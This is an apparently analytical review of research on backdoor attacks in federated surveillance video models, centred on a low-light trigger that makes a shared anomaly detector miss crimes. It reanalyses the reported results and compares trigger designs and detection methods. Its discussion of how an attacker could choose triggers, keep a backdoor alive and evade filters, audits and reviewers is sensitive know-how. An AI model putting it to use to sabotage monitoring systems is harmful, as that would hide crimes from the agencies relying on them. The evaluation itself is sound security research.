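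An attacker in a federation of four has less need to follow this advice, since every client takes part in every round and the attacker can renew the backdoor in any of them. The advice matters more for how long the backdoor lasts once the attacker stops. Kaur and colleagues used the doubled rate throughout, so their experiments cannot show whether a lower rate would have made the backdoor last longer.

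The higher learning rate also increases the attacker's influence beyond the scale factor of 1.5. In a single training step, doubling the rate doubles the update, and multiplying by 1.5 then makes it three times as large as the same data would otherwise have produced. Over a full pass through the data, the ratio will differ because the gradient changes from step to step.

### How strong is this attacker?

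An attacker that closes 57% of the gap between a parameter and its target each round leaves 43% of the gap after one round, 18% after two and 8% after three, provided the target stays the same and honest clients don't change the parameter. The smallest agency, with 148 videos and the same scale factor, would close about 15% of the gap per round and need 15 rounds to close 90%. Even if the server weighted all four agencies equally, one malicious agency would close 37.5% per round.

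Neurotoxin's attacker had far less influence, supplying one update in ten during the rounds it attacked and between about 0.2% and 1% of all updates over training. In the test with 100 devices per round, its share was 1 in 2,000. STAIN-FL's results therefore apply to an attacker who has taken over the largest member of a very small federation, and do not show that an ordinary member of a larger federation could do the same.

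The simulated attacker is also weaker than it could be in other ways. It starts early, in round 50 of 1,000. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted very early fade quickly, because the shared model is still learning patterns common to all clients and its parameters change a lot. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted after the first 1,000 tended to last a long time. Choe and colleagues attacked only after their models had finished learning. STAIN-FL's attacker could also leave out the FedProx penalty, but it seems to apply it, since Kaur and colleagues credit the penalty with restraining the attacker's updates.

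The attack also needs enough local examples of the condition. The compromised agency trains on 80% of its 300 anomalous videos, or 240. If one in five were dark, B would contain 48 videos. At the smallest agency, the same proportion would yield about 13. Kaur and colleagues do not report how many videos they relabelled.

Finally, the attacker must be able to tell which videos show the condition. A program can measure average brightness, but finding crowds or indoor scenes requires a person or another model to classify the footage. Kaur and colleagues do not explain in their paper how they marked videos as low-light, and refer readers to a code repository for the implementation. This omission affects the measurement as well as the attack, because the same rule determines which test videos count as triggered.

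## How well did the low-light attack work on surveillance video?

At its strongest, the attack made the shared model miss more than half of the crimes and accidents filmed in low light. The milder of its two versions did this while lowering clean accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The error rate later settled at roughly 20% to 25%, which Kaur and colleagues interpret as evidence that the backdoor survives for hundreds of rounds. However, they give no baseline error rate, and an unattacked model might miss just as many of these events.

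### Federated models for surveillance

Video anomaly detection trains a model to pick out rare events, such as fights and car crashes, from long stretches of ordinary footage. Federated versions are recent. Al-lahham, Zaheer and colleagues (2024) describe theirs as the first rigorous attempt in *Collaborative Learning of Anomalies with Privacy (CLAP) for Unsupervised Video Anomaly Detection*. They give the examples of a police department that won't share street footage because of the public's privacy concerns, and a daycare centre that would need every parent's consent to share its footage.

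Their method, CLAP, needs no labels. Each participant sorts its own videos into probably normal and probably anomalous, using statistics such as how unevenly the footage changes from one segment to the next. It trains a model on these guesses and sends it to a server, which combines the participants' models using FedAvg. The shared model's predictions then help correct the guesses.

Participants get a much better model by training together than by training alone. On UCF-Crime, the dataset that Kaur and colleagues also used, Al-lahham and colleagues report a score of 78.0% for joint training, 63.9% for participants training alone, and 80.9% for a model trained on all the videos in one place. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random anomalous frame above a random normal one, so guessing would give 50%.

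*Parser-Free VLM Verification for Federated Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists several successors, including FedVAD, which also learns from descriptions written by a GPT model. Other recent designs federate only a small model and leave harder judgements to a large vision-language model, which interprets both images and text. In *Federated Binary Gating with Server-Side Vision-Language Inference for Surveillance Anomaly Classification* (Puech, Thuau and colleagues, 2026), a small federated model on each client sends only the videos it flags as suspicious to the server, where the larger model sorts them by type of incident. A low-light backdoor in the small model would be serious here, because a video it classifies as normal never leaves the client.

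None of these papers documents real agencies training a surveillance model together. Puech and colleagues describe a "real three-node deployment", but the nodes were a laptop and two computers with consumer graphics cards. *Privacy-Preserving Video Anomaly Detection* (2024), a survey, describes how a city's parks, hospitals and stations could train a joint model. The four agencies in STAIN-FL are simulated.

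### UCF-Crime and the simulated agencies

*Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (Sultani, Chen and Shah, 2018) introduced UCF-Crime, a dataset of 1,900 surveillance videos totalling 128 hours. Half show ordinary activity and half contain at least one of 13 kinds of anomaly, such as burglary, arson or a road accident. Ten annotators found the videos by searching YouTube and LiveLeak in several languages. They rejected edited clips, pranks, news footage and anything filmed with a hand-held camera.

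*Video Anomaly Detection for Smart Surveillance* (2020) notes that the dataset covers varied lighting, so an attacker can find dark videos without making any. But the annotators threw out videos in which the anomaly was unclear, which probably removed much of the darkest footage and left low-light crimes that a person can still recognise. Real night cameras would also film crimes that nobody could make out, so the baseline error could be higher in practice than on this dataset.

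Kaur and colleagues set aside 380 videos, half of them anomalous, as the server's test set. They divided the other 1,520 among the four clients by type of anomaly, with some types shared to imitate agencies whose responsibilities overlap. This makes the data non-IID, but also makes the trigger harder to interpret. If most of the dark crimes at the compromised agency were burglaries, the model could have learned to label burglaries as normal regardless of lighting. Comparing results on dark and well-lit burglaries would help show whether this happened, but Kaur and colleagues report a single rate for all low-light anomalies.

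### Sparse and continuous attacks

Training lasted 1,000 rounds, and the attack began in round 50. The compromised client poisoned throughout the attack phase in the continuous version and intermittently in the sparse version. Kaur and colleagues tested both versions under FedAvg and FedProx, with five values of k, the share of the update that the attacker's mask keeps. They ran each of the 20 configurations five times. The attack phase was short and must have ended around round 81, because they count 919 rounds after one of the sparse attacks.

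The table gives averages across the five values of k.

| Measure | Aggregation rule | Sparse attack | Continuous attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean drop in clean accuracy | FedAvg | 1.66% | 7.51% |
| Mean drop in clean accuracy | FedProx | 1.03% | 4.23% |
| Peak attack success rate | FedAvg | 56.7% | 77.1% |
| Peak attack success rate | FedProx | 54.2% | 72.6% |

Kaur and colleagues call an attack stealthy if clean accuracy during the attack phase averages less than 5% below its level in the five rounds before. They chose 5% because accuracy fluctuates by 2% to 3% from round to round without an attack. A drop of five percentage points is 19 of the 380 test videos. Every sparse attack met this standard. Under FedAvg, every continuous attack failed it, and the drop grew as the attacker kept more of its update. Under FedProx, continuous attacks passed only at low values of k.

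FedProx therefore reduced the damage to clean accuracy, but it lowered the attack's peak success rate by only 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points. A federation might still prefer FedProx because it seems to lower ordinary performance only slightly. Without an attacker, Al-lahham and colleagues scored 73.4% with FedProx and 74.0% with FedAvg.

The clean-accuracy figures may understate the harm, because a model in round 50 of 1,000 is probably still improving. If honest training would have added two points during the attack phase, a measured drop of 1.66 points would mean a true loss of 3.66. A fair comparison would use a run of the same length with no attacker.

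The table also pairs the average drop in accuracy with the peak attack success rate. A sparse attack could reduce accuracy sharply in the rounds when the client poisons its update and let it recover in between, so the average drop would still look small. The summary figures don't include how far accuracy fell when the backdoor was strongest, which is what matters if the server checks accuracy every round.

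The sparse attack peaked at 56.7%, only slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing between two labels. The model could have learned to label dark footage as normal, or it could just have been confused by it. Confusion is a less likely explanation for the continuous attack's 77.1%.

Small differences between these rates mean little. Kaur and colleagues don't say how many of the 190 anomalous test videos were dark. If one in five were, each rate would be based on 38 videos, and the gap between 56.7% and 54.2% would be about one video. Repeating the training five times averages out some of the randomness in training, but it doesn't reduce the effect of which dark videos happened to be in the test set.

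### How long the backdoor lasted

Kaur and colleagues argue that the sparse attack is more dangerous because its backdoor fades more slowly. They write in their abstract that under FedAvg the backdoor "remains above" a 25% success rate for an average of 336 rounds after the attack. That figure is the total number of rounds above 25%, not the length of an unbroken stretch, as the wording suggests. The rate was below 25% in the other 583 or so rounds.

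The next table averages the counts for each threshold across the five values of k. The last column instead gives the number of rounds until the success rate fell below 25% and, by the stated definition, stayed there.

| Attack | Rule | Rounds at 50% or more | At 40% or more | At 30% or more | At 25% or more | Rounds until stable below 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | FedAvg | 3 | 15 | 137 | 336 | 120 |
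| Continuous | FedAvg | 8 | 17 | 121 | 301 | 82 |
| Sparse | FedProx | 2 | 20 | 145 | 308 | 119 |
| Continuous | FedProx | 6 | 25 | 149 | 316 | 136 |

Once the sparse attack stopped, the model missed at least half of the crimes in dark footage in only two or three of the remaining rounds. An attacker would benefit from the peak only if the agencies deployed the model almost immediately, because the backdoor had mostly faded by round 1,000. Kaur and colleagues did not test an attack near the end of training, which would leave the backdoor less time to fade.

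The evidence that sparse attacks last longer is weak. Under FedAvg the sparse backdoor did take longer to stabilise, but under FedProx the order is reversed, both for stabilisation and for the count of rounds above 25%. Even the FedAvg result comes largely from one value of k, as the stabilisation times show:

| Share of update kept (k) | Sparse, FedAvg | Continuous, FedAvg | Sparse, FedProx | Continuous, FedProx |
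|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 53 | 110 | 198 |
| 10% | 127 | 81 | 134 | 90 |
| 15% | 58 | 70 | 84 | 92 |
| 20% | 55 | 95 | 160 | 179 |
| 25% | 111 | 110 | 109 | 120 |

Without the first row, the FedAvg averages are 88 rounds for sparse attacks and 89 for continuous ones. Kaur and colleagues use that row, with 250 rounds for the sparse attack and 53 for the continuous one, to argue that continuous poisoning creates a strong backdoor that erodes quickly, while sparse poisoning creates a weaker one that resists dilution. But at the same value of k, neither backdoor stabilised below 20% before training ended. At three of the other four values of k, the continuous backdoor took longer than the sparse one to stabilise below 20%.

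The stabilisation times also conflict with the counts. For example, if the success rate of the sparse attack under FedAvg with k = 20% fell below 25% after 55 rounds and stayed there, at most 55 rounds could have been above 25%, but the count is 308. All 20 configurations have the same problem.

Smoothing could account for some of this. According to a note on the stabilisation figures, a value of 20 means that the backdoor stabilised "within the first measurement window", which suggests that Kaur and colleagues averaged the rate over 20 rounds at a time. An average can stay below 25% even if individual rounds often exceed it. For example, rates of 30%, 16%, 28% and 18% average 23%. In the configuration above, the success rate after the attack had a standard deviation of 5.8 points. If the rate followed a bell curve centred on 22.5% with that spread, it would exceed 25% in a third of the 919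 rounds, or about 306, close to the reported 308.

However, the explanation fails at the next threshold. The same backdoor supposedly stabilised below 20% after 77 rounds. A rate that varied around 20% with the same spread would exceed 25% in about 19% of the remaining 842 rounds, or roughly 160 rounds. Even if the rate had also exceeded 25% in all of the first 77 rounds, the total would be about 240.

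The numbers would be consistent if "stabilised" meant only that one 20-round average fell below the threshold, regardless of what happened later. They could also be consistent if Kaur and colleagues counted rounds in individual runs but measured stabilisation on the average of the five runs, which fluctuates less. The code that produced the tables would show which explanation is right. Until that is clear, the stabilisation times can't be taken as the times when the backdoor ended.

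One pattern in the sparse attacks supports the idea behind the mask, that a backdoor confined to fewer, quieter parameters is harder to overwrite. The number of rounds above 25% tends to fall as k rises, from 382 at k = 5% to 293 at k = 25% under FedAvg, and from 358 to 273 under FedProx. Continuous attacks show no such trend, and each figure is based on only five runs.

### What would an unattacked model have missed?

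The tables give no error rate for low-light crimes in a model trained without an attacker. Plots of the first 500 rounds include the period before the attack, but a model's performance after 49 rounds is a poor guide to how it would perform after several hundred more without an attacker.

As a rough comparison, a federated model that Puech and colleagues trained on UCF-Crime with no attacker missed 29.3% of anomalous videos, or 22.9% at a more sensitive setting. That model was small and used low-resolution frames, and the one in STAIN-FL may well be better because it builds on I3D. But the 29.3% covers crimes in all lighting, and dark ones are probably harder to detect. A residual error of 20% to 25% on dark crimes would therefore not be unusual for a model with no backdoor.

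If the baseline error varied around 22.5% with the spread described above, an unattacked model would exceed 25% in about 300 rounds, so ordinary errors could account for nearly all of the 336 rounds reported in the abstract. Other results also suggest this, since 15 of the 20 counts of rounds above 25% lie between 272 and 327, even though the attacks' peak success rates differed by about 20 points.

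The size of the fluctuations after the attack also depended little on how the client had attacked. The standard deviation was 5.8 to 6.4 points under FedAvg and 6.8 to 7.4 under FedProx, whatever the version of the attack or the value of k. Kaur and colleagues conclude that the backdoor's residual volatility depends on the aggregation rule, but it may be the normal volatility of a model trained under that rule. The standard deviation over ten rounds took several hundred rounds to fall below five points, and in four FedProx configurations it never fell below three. Fluctuations could subside just as slowly in honest training as the model improves.

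The trend with k is the best evidence that the baseline does not explain all the results, since an honest model's errors would not depend on an attacker's mask. But at most it suggests that the sparse attacks with the smallest masks left some lasting damage. It does not support Kaur and colleagues' conclusion that honest aggregation alone cannot remove the backdoor.

The peak error is better evidence that the attack had an effect. If the baseline was 22.5%, the sparse attack under FedAvg raised the error by about 34 points and the continuous attack by about 55. Both estimates would be too high if crimes in dark footage were harder for the model to classify at that early stage of training.

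A second missing control is the error on well-lit crimes, which Kaur and colleagues would need to report alongside the error on dark ones to show that low light was the trigger. The attack may have made the model more likely to classify any video as normal, in which case it would miss more well-lit crimes as well. Stable clean accuracy does not rule this out, because such a shift also reduces false alarms, which can offset the extra misses. For example, when Puech and colleagues switched to a more sensitive setting, missed anomalies fell from 41 to 32 out of 140 and false alarms rose from 50 to 60 out of 150, but the number of correct decisions changed only from 199 to 198.

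### Missing comparisons

Kaur and colleagues proposed two other triggers, indoor settings and crowds, but did not test them. Both could behave quite differently from low light. Shoplifting happens almost entirely indoors, so an indoor trigger would cover nearly every shoplifting example and leave few outdoor ones for comparison. A crowd may hide the event itself, which would raise the baseline error, and the attacker would have to decide how many people make a crowd.

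Kaur and colleagues also ran no attack with a patch trigger, so their results cannot show that low light attracts less suspicion than a coloured square or that its backdoor lasts longer. The small drop in clean accuracy might be due entirely to the sparse schedule, not the trigger. They themselves credit the schedule, since the sparse attacks stayed below the 5% threshold under both aggregation rules and with every mask.

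They define stealth only by the accuracy of the shared model, not by whether a server that inspects individual updates would notice the masked one. Neither FedAvg nor FedProx screens out suspicious updates, so the experiment tests the attack against servers with no defence designed to stop it.

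## Do honest clients' own dark or crowded scenes erase the backdoor?

Even a server with no defence has some protection against a low-light backdoor, because honest clients also film crimes in the dark and label them anomalous. Training on this footage works against the compromised client, which trains the shared model to classify such crimes as normal. An attacker who uses a coloured square as the trigger doesn't have this problem, because no honest client has footage with the square in it.

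Experiments on photographs, handwriting and text suggest that correct examples weaken a backdoor and make it fade sooner, but often fail to prevent it. In low light, their effect depends on how much dark footage each agency holds, which Kaur and colleagues do not report.

### Sixty false labels against 92 true ones

Suppose 20% of the anomalous videos at every agency are dark. The compromised agency has 300 anomalous videos, so it mislabels 60. The other three have 220, 160 and 80, which gives them 44 + 32 + 16 = 92 correctly labeled dark videos. The attacker multiplies its update by 1.5, so its 60 videos count for about 90, almost as many as the honest agencies' 92. (Each agency trains on only 80% of its videos, but this reduces both counts in proportion.) In a federation of 100 equal agencies, the same attacker would have a weight of 1.5 against the honest agencies' combined 99.

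This count is only a rough guide, because the server averages updates, not labels, and the effect of a video on an update depends on how wrong the model currently is about it. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to "anomalous" when it sees a dark crime. With the usual loss function, a video's influence on the model's output is proportional to the gap between p and the label, which is 0 for normal and 1 for anomalous. If all dark crimes looked alike to the model, the two sides would be:

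push towards "normal" = 90 × p

push towards "anomalous" = 92 × (1 − p)

If p is 0.9 when the attack begins, the attacker's push is 81 and the honest clients' push is 9.2, so the backdoor forms quickly even though the counts are nearly equal. As p falls, the honest clients' push grows, and the two sides balance at p = 92/182, or 0.51. The model would then be close to guessing on dark crimes. Once the attacker stops, nothing opposes the honest clients and p rises again.

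The attack also doubles the learning rate, which could raise the attacker's 90 to about 180. That would move the balance to p = 0.34, and the model would classify most dark crimes as normal. But the attack's mask blocks the attacker's updates to 75–95% of the parameters, so only honest clients change those.

The honest clients' uneventful dark footage may also help the attacker. If 20% of normal videos are dark too, the four agencies together hold 152 dark normal videos and 152 dark crimes, so darkness doesn't help predict the label. After the attacker relabels its 60 dark crimes as normal, 212 of the 304 dark videos (about 70%) have the label "normal", and the model can reduce its error by treating darkness as a sign that a video is normal. A crowd could work even better as a trigger if crowds appear mostly in ordinary footage, because the honest data would already link crowds to the "normal"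 label.

### Green cars and striped walls

Bagdasaryan and colleagues avoided conflicts between honest clients' labels and the attacker's in their image experiments, because only the attacker had pictures of the trigger cars. CIFAR-10 has just 30 green cars and 21 with racing stripes.

The backdoor still faded over the 95 rounds that followed a single malicious update. Honest clients had thousands of pictures of other cars, and training on those presumably changed some of the parameters that the malicious update had changed. A backdoor can therefore weaken even if honest clients never see its trigger, as long as they train on similar images.

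The striped wall worked better than green paint as a trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that green cars are closer to honest clients' data, so honest updates are more likely to overwrite that backdoor. The striped wall's success may not carry over to darkness, which is a less unusual background. The comparison is also weak because each trigger had only three test pictures.

They add that exclusive access to the trigger is not "a fundamental requirement". They write that if the trigger resembles features in honest clients' data, the attack still succeeds but the backdoor fades from the shared model faster. They describe no image experiment that tests this. Their best evidence comes from word prediction, where backdoors triggered by common phrases such as "like driving" tended to fade sooner than those triggered by unusual ones. The "like driving" backdoor still stayed effective for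 more than 20 rounds after one malicious update.

The structure of the language model helps explain the difference. About 94% of its parameters are word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data. If few people type the trigger, few honest updates change its embeddings. A rare trigger also requires a smaller malicious update. To make the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", the attacker needed an update of size 53.3. Replacing "is", which occurs 8.6 million times in the Reddit data, with "tastes", which occurs about 11,000 times, halved this to 26.7.

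Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern among triggers of different lengths, since a shorter phrase matches more sentences. Without gradient masking, a three-word trigger lasted 78 rounds, a two-word trigger 54, and a one-word trigger 32. Masking closed the gap between the longest and shortest triggers, so it may compensate for a common trigger. It is less clear that masking would work for low light, because a vision model has no separate set of parameters for darkness, and honest clients probably change many of the parameters involved whenever they train on any video.

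### Giving honest clients the same inputs

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested attacks in which honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs. Their data were handwritten characters, divided among clients by writer. Without defences, the attack's performance depended largely on the fraction of attackers and the complexity of the targeted task. A low-light backdoor may count as a complex task because it has to cover everything from arson to car crashes.

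Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, proposed the opposite of a common trigger. Their attacker targets edge cases, inputs that an ordinary model would probably classify correctly but that almost never occur in the training or test data. Formally, a set of inputs is a p-edge-case set if

P(x) ≤ p for every input x in the set,

where P(x) is the probability of x under the data distribution and p is small but greater than zero.

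They chose edge cases for five tasks:

- photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, labelled "truck"
- sevens from old Swedish church records, labelled "1"
- people in traditional Cretan costume, with a randomly chosen wrong label
- favourable tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos, labelled negative
- sentences about Athens, completed with unflattering words

CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest planes, so Wang and colleagues downloaded 245 photographs of them and used 196 for training and 49 for testing. They report that these backdoors can succeed when only 0.5% to 1% of clients are malicious.

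Wang and colleagues then gave honest clients some of the rare inputs with correct labels. The attacker held all of the rare inputs in one version, half in another and a tenth in a third. On all five tasks, the attack became less effective as the honest clients' share grew, though it was still relatively strong with an even split. They attribute the decline to honest training that "erases" the backdoor. For the Athens sentences, the version least favourable to the attacker spread 72,000 copies of a flattering sentence among 80,000 clients.

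In the surveillance example, the attacker holds 60 of the 152 dark crimes, or 39%, which lies between the even split and the one-tenth version. This suggests that the correction would weaken a low-light backdoor without preventing it. The surveillance attacker has far more weight in each round than one client among hundreds, which favors the backdoor. But all four agencies take part in every round, which makes the correction more constant than in Wang and colleagues' image test. There, the server chose only 10 of 200 clients per round, and many rounds may have included few honest examples of the trigger.

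### Why similar inputs are harder to separate

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for choosing rare inputs. It starts from adversarial examples. Suppose that for each of m inputs, a change of size at most ε is enough to make the model misclassify it. Their theorem states that, under certain conditions, an attacker can cause the same errors by leaving the inputs alone and changing the weights W of one layer of the network to W′. The model's output on all the other inputs in the dataset stays exactly the same, and the required change is bounded:

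‖W − W′‖ ≤ ε√m / ρ

Here ρ measures how distinct the inputs are in that layer's representation. If the layer represents one input almost as a combination of others, ρ is close to zero and the bound allows a very large change. With ε = 0.1 and m = 100, the bound is 0.5 when ρ = 2 and 10 when ρ = 0.1.

For the same construction, the change must be at least as large as the effect needed on a backdoor input divided by its distance from an honest input, so halving the distance doubles the minimum change. Wang and colleagues take this as indirect support for edge cases, which lie far from ordinary data. The same reasoning counts against low light as a trigger. The attacker's dark burglary and another agency's dark burglary may be nearly identical inputs, yet the model has to label the attacker's normal and the other agency's anomalous.

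The theorem requires the layer's representations of all the inputs to be linearly independent. This is demanding because the layer must then receive at least as many numbers per input as there are inputs in the dataset. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, that would be at least 50,000 numbers per image. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that one client can reach them through local training and averaging.

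Two further results concern detection. Deciding whether a network ever disagrees with a correct reference function is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case, though a particular backdoor may be easy to find. The second result is that a backdoor can occupy such a tiny part of the input space that a gradient-guided search will almost certainly miss it. The proof sketch for this result contains a slip, because its backdoor region consists of inputs whose average value is at least one half, and half of all uniformly random inputs meet that condition. Raising the threshold to three quarters would repair it. The result doesn't help an attacker who uses low light as the trigger, since anyone who tests the model on crimes filmed in the dark is already testing inputs that contain the trigger.

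### Triggers from outside the task

Wang and colleagues excluded inputs with a probability of zero because these are relatively easy to detect. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning*, build their attack on such inputs, which are unrelated to the model's task. They argue that a model that generalises well may classify an edge case correctly despite the attack. But a picture of a handwritten digit has no correct label in a model trained to classify only animals and vehicles, so honest clients have no correctly labelled examples to counter the backdoor.

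In the main experiment, 4 of 20 clients replaced 30% of their CIFAR-10 pictures with handwritten digits and gave all the digits one label. With plain averaging, the shared model assigned that label to 99% of new digits. When the server discarded every malicious update, the rate was 6%. Accuracy on clean pictures was about 92% with or without the attack.

Wang and colleagues were right to worry about detection. Two existing filters blocked about 95% of the basic attack's malicious updates, so Xu and colleagues had to add terms to the attacker's training that keep its model close to an honest one. The 99% figure comes from this disguised version.

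Their practical example is a traffic-sign model that mistakes a roadside house number for a sign. They tested something close to this with German traffic signs and photographs of house numbers, and the disguised attack succeeded 94% and 96% of the time against the same two filters. But this kind of backdoor makes the model see something that isn't there, whereas a burglar wants it to miss a real burglary. Surveillance models train on footage of burglaries, so the trigger has to appear in that kind of footage, and honest clients may have burglary footage that contains it too.

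### Frequency, lifespan and usefulness

A trigger's rarity protects the backdoor but limits how often anyone can use it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that edge-case failures are unlikely to happen often or affect many users, but they worry that the failures would disproportionately affect small groups, such as people with unusual handwriting.

| Trigger | What honest clients hold | Likely correction | Use to an attacker |
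|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | Many correctly labelled examples | Strong | Hides many crimes, if the backdoor lasts |
| Green car | Few examples, but many similar cars | Moderate | Affects an occasional car |
| Southwest plane | Almost no examples | Weak | Affects very few images |
| Handwritten digit in a photo classifier | None, and no correct label exists | Indirect at most | Causes false detections, but cannot hide a crime |

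If a condition is ten times rarer and the backdoor lasts ten times longer, the total number of errors stays the same. The word-prediction results suggest that a backdoor's lifespan grows more slowly than its trigger's rarity. Zhang and colleagues' unmasked backdoor lasted only 2.4 times as long with three fixed words as with one, although the longer phrase presumably occurs far less than half as often. A common trigger may therefore cause more errors in total, but most of them would come soon after the attack.

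The better trigger depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who wants surveillance to fail broadly, and who can keep poisoning or strike just before training ends, might prefer darkness. Someone planning a single burglary months later needs the backdoor to last, so a rare object that the burglar can carry would be better. In Kaur and colleagues' experiments, the low-light backdoor's strongest effect ended almost as soon as the poisoning did.

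### When only one agency works in the dark

Low light would meet less correction if most of the dark footage belonged to the compromised agency. Non-IID data makes this possible. The same calculation with different assumed shares shows how much it could matter:

| Dark share of crimes at the compromised agency | Dark share elsewhere | False labels × 1.5 | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 90 | 92 |
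| 40% | 5% | 180 | 23 |
| 5% | 30% | 22.5 | 138 |

The attacker has an advantage of almost eight to one in the second row, while the honest clients have one of about six to one in the third. Crowd scenes could be spread even more unevenly across clients than dark ones, since an agency that polices stations films crowds every day and one that guards warehouses may almost never see them.

Kaur and colleagues divided their videos by type of incident, not by lighting, so it is unclear which row is closest to their experiment. Their split could still reduce the conflict between labels. If the compromised agency's dark crimes are mostly burglaries and the other agencies' are mostly road accidents, the model can learn to ignore dark burglaries without misclassifying the accidents. The other agencies' training would then counteract the backdoor less, but the backdoor would hide only burglaries.

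Differences between clients' data also help an attacker by making malicious updates harder to detect. Xu and colleagues simulated a network of 100 clients, 20 of which took part in each round. The two filters held the attack's success rate to about 10% or less when the clients' data were alike, but it rose to almost 100% when the data differed. This result concerns whether malicious updates get into the average, while the label counts concern what happens to the backdoor once they do.

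An uneven distribution of dark footage protects the backdoor only while the attacker controls the agency that holds most of it. In the second row of the table, the compromised agency has 120 of the federation's 143 dark crimes. If it resumes honest training, those 120 videos return with correct labels and do the most to erase the backdoor. Until then, most of the missed crimes would be in that agency's own footage, because the others rarely film in the dark. An attacker who broke into one agency to hide crimes from the other three would therefore gain little from a trigger those three seldom encounter.

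## Why do contextual triggers look less suspicious than patches?

Kaur and colleagues expect a dark scene to attract less suspicion than an artificial pattern. This is true almost by definition for a person looking at the footage, because it contains nothing artificial. The advantage is smaller when someone checks the training labels, and a test of overall accuracy is more likely to reveal a low-light backdoor than one triggered by a patch. Software that reconstructs triggers would probably miss a low-light backdoor, but the best-known method would also miss a patch in a model with only two labels.

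### Viewing the footage

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues used a typical patch, a white square covering about 1% of the picture. They chose it because nothing like it occurred naturally in their images, so anyone who notices the square has reason to ask how it got there. A viewer would have no reason to ask that about the darkness in a recording of a burglary.

Natural triggers that an attacker adds with software can still look edited. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) used an image-editing model to put sunglasses on people in photographs, then manually discarded results with distorted faces or inconsistent lighting. Photographs taken in real low light don't need this check because the trigger isn't edited in.

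A contextual trigger's less suspicious appearance helps an attacker only if someone watches the footage. Agencies use surveillance models so that staff don't have to watch everything, and a successful backdoor stops the model from flagging the clip. Even a white square in the corner of a burglary clip could therefore go unseen until someone reviewed the recording.

Software can also inspect inputs. One method, STRIP, blends each incoming picture with random clean ones and checks whether the label changes. A bright patch stays visible in the blend, so the model keeps giving the attacker's label. Wenger and colleagues found in face-recognition tests that real objects were harder to see after blending. STRIP caught only 11% to 41% of the triggered photographs, depending on the object, when set to wrongly flag 5% of clean ones. Low light would probably escape detection too, because blending a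 dark frame with a bright one gives medium brightness. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, concludes that simple input filters often fail against triggers that match natural patterns in the data.

### Auditing the training data

A training image with a patch usually gives an auditor two signs of tampering, the patch and a wrong label. A poisoned video in STAIN-FL gives only the wrong label, which the attacker can't remove because the model learns the backdoor from the false labels.

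An attacker who uses a patch as the trigger can keep the labels correct, but the attack is then weaker. Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned 1.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images in several ways. Two attacks with wrong labels cut accuracy on triggered images to 20% and 50%, while one with correct labels cut it only to 76%. Accuracy on clean images was about 87% in all three cases.

An auditor might blame a single wrong label on a tired annotator, especially if the clip is hard to make out. But the attacker in STAIN-FL relabels every dark video of a crime at the compromised agency as normal. An auditor who sorted the videos by brightness would find no dark ones labelled anomalous, which is much harder to explain as an accident. The server cannot do this audit because the videos never leave the agency.

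Existing datasets contain plenty of material for such attacks. For *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger and colleagues built a graph that links objects by how often they appear together. Objects with many strong links, such as jeans, became candidate triggers. They then selected classes that rarely appeared in the same pictures, because overlaps made the model less accurate. Without this step, clean accuracy was 58% instead of 72%. They found many usable sets in both ImageNet and Open Images, even though they required at least 200 ordinary and 50 triggered photographs per class.

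Automated audits did poorly on these photographs. Activation Clustering, which compares the artificial neurons that each image activates, found about 10% of the poisoned pictures. Spectral Signatures, which looks for statistical outliers inside the model, found 65%, but deleting the pictures it flagged and retraining lowered the attack's success by only 4% on average. Poisoned pictures usually made up 20% of the training data, so the roughly one-third that Spectral Signatures missed would still have made up about 8% of the remaining data.

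### Reviewing a missed crime

Kaur and colleagues argue that poor footage hides the attack because models perform worse on it anyway. They did not test this on reviewers, but a calculation shows when it could work. Suppose an honest model misses 20% of crimes filmed in the dark, a backdoored model misses 57%, and a reviewer initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 1%. One missed crime is 2.85 times as likely with the backdoor as without it, which raises the reviewer's estimate only to about 3%.

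Repeated failures are stronger evidence of a backdoor. If the model misses six of the next ten dark crimes, the estimated probability of a backdoor rises from 1% to about 31%, because that result is 45 times as likely with the backdoor as without it. This calculation assumes the reviewer knows the baseline error rate. If the reviewer thinks a model without a backdoor would miss half of all dark crimes, six misses out of ten are only 1.2 times as likely with the backdoor and barely change the estimate.

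A backdoor triggered by darkness is easiest to mistake for ordinary error when a clean model already fails often in the dark, but then the backdoor also adds less. If a clean model already missed 50% of crimes filmed in the dark, an attack that raised the rate to 57% would be easy to overlook and of little use to a burglar. A reviewer can't explain failures triggered by a small patch the same way, since a square in the corner would rarely make a clean model fail.

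### The cost in overall accuracy

Let q be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, which here means dark crimes. Let e₀ be the model's error on them before the attack and e₁ the error afterwards. If errors on all other inputs stay the same, then

loss of accuracy = q × (e₁ − e₀).

If we assume a baseline error of 20%, the sparse attack's peak error of about 57% is an increase of 37 percentage points. The attack then stays within Kaur and colleagues' 5% limit for stealth as long as q, the share of test videos that show dark crimes, is below 0.05/0.37, or 13.5%. Their test set of 380 videos could therefore include up to 51 dark crimes, or 27% of the anomalous videos. For the continuous attack, whose error peaks at 77%, the maximum is 33 dark crimes.

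The formula also suggests that the continuous attack harmed the model's performance outside the dark as well. If one in five anomalous test videos were dark, q would be 10%, and an error of 77% in every round would reduce performance by 5.7 points. The reported average loss under FedAvg was 7.5 points, so at least 1.8 would have come from other videos. Fewer false alarms at night could offset part of the loss.

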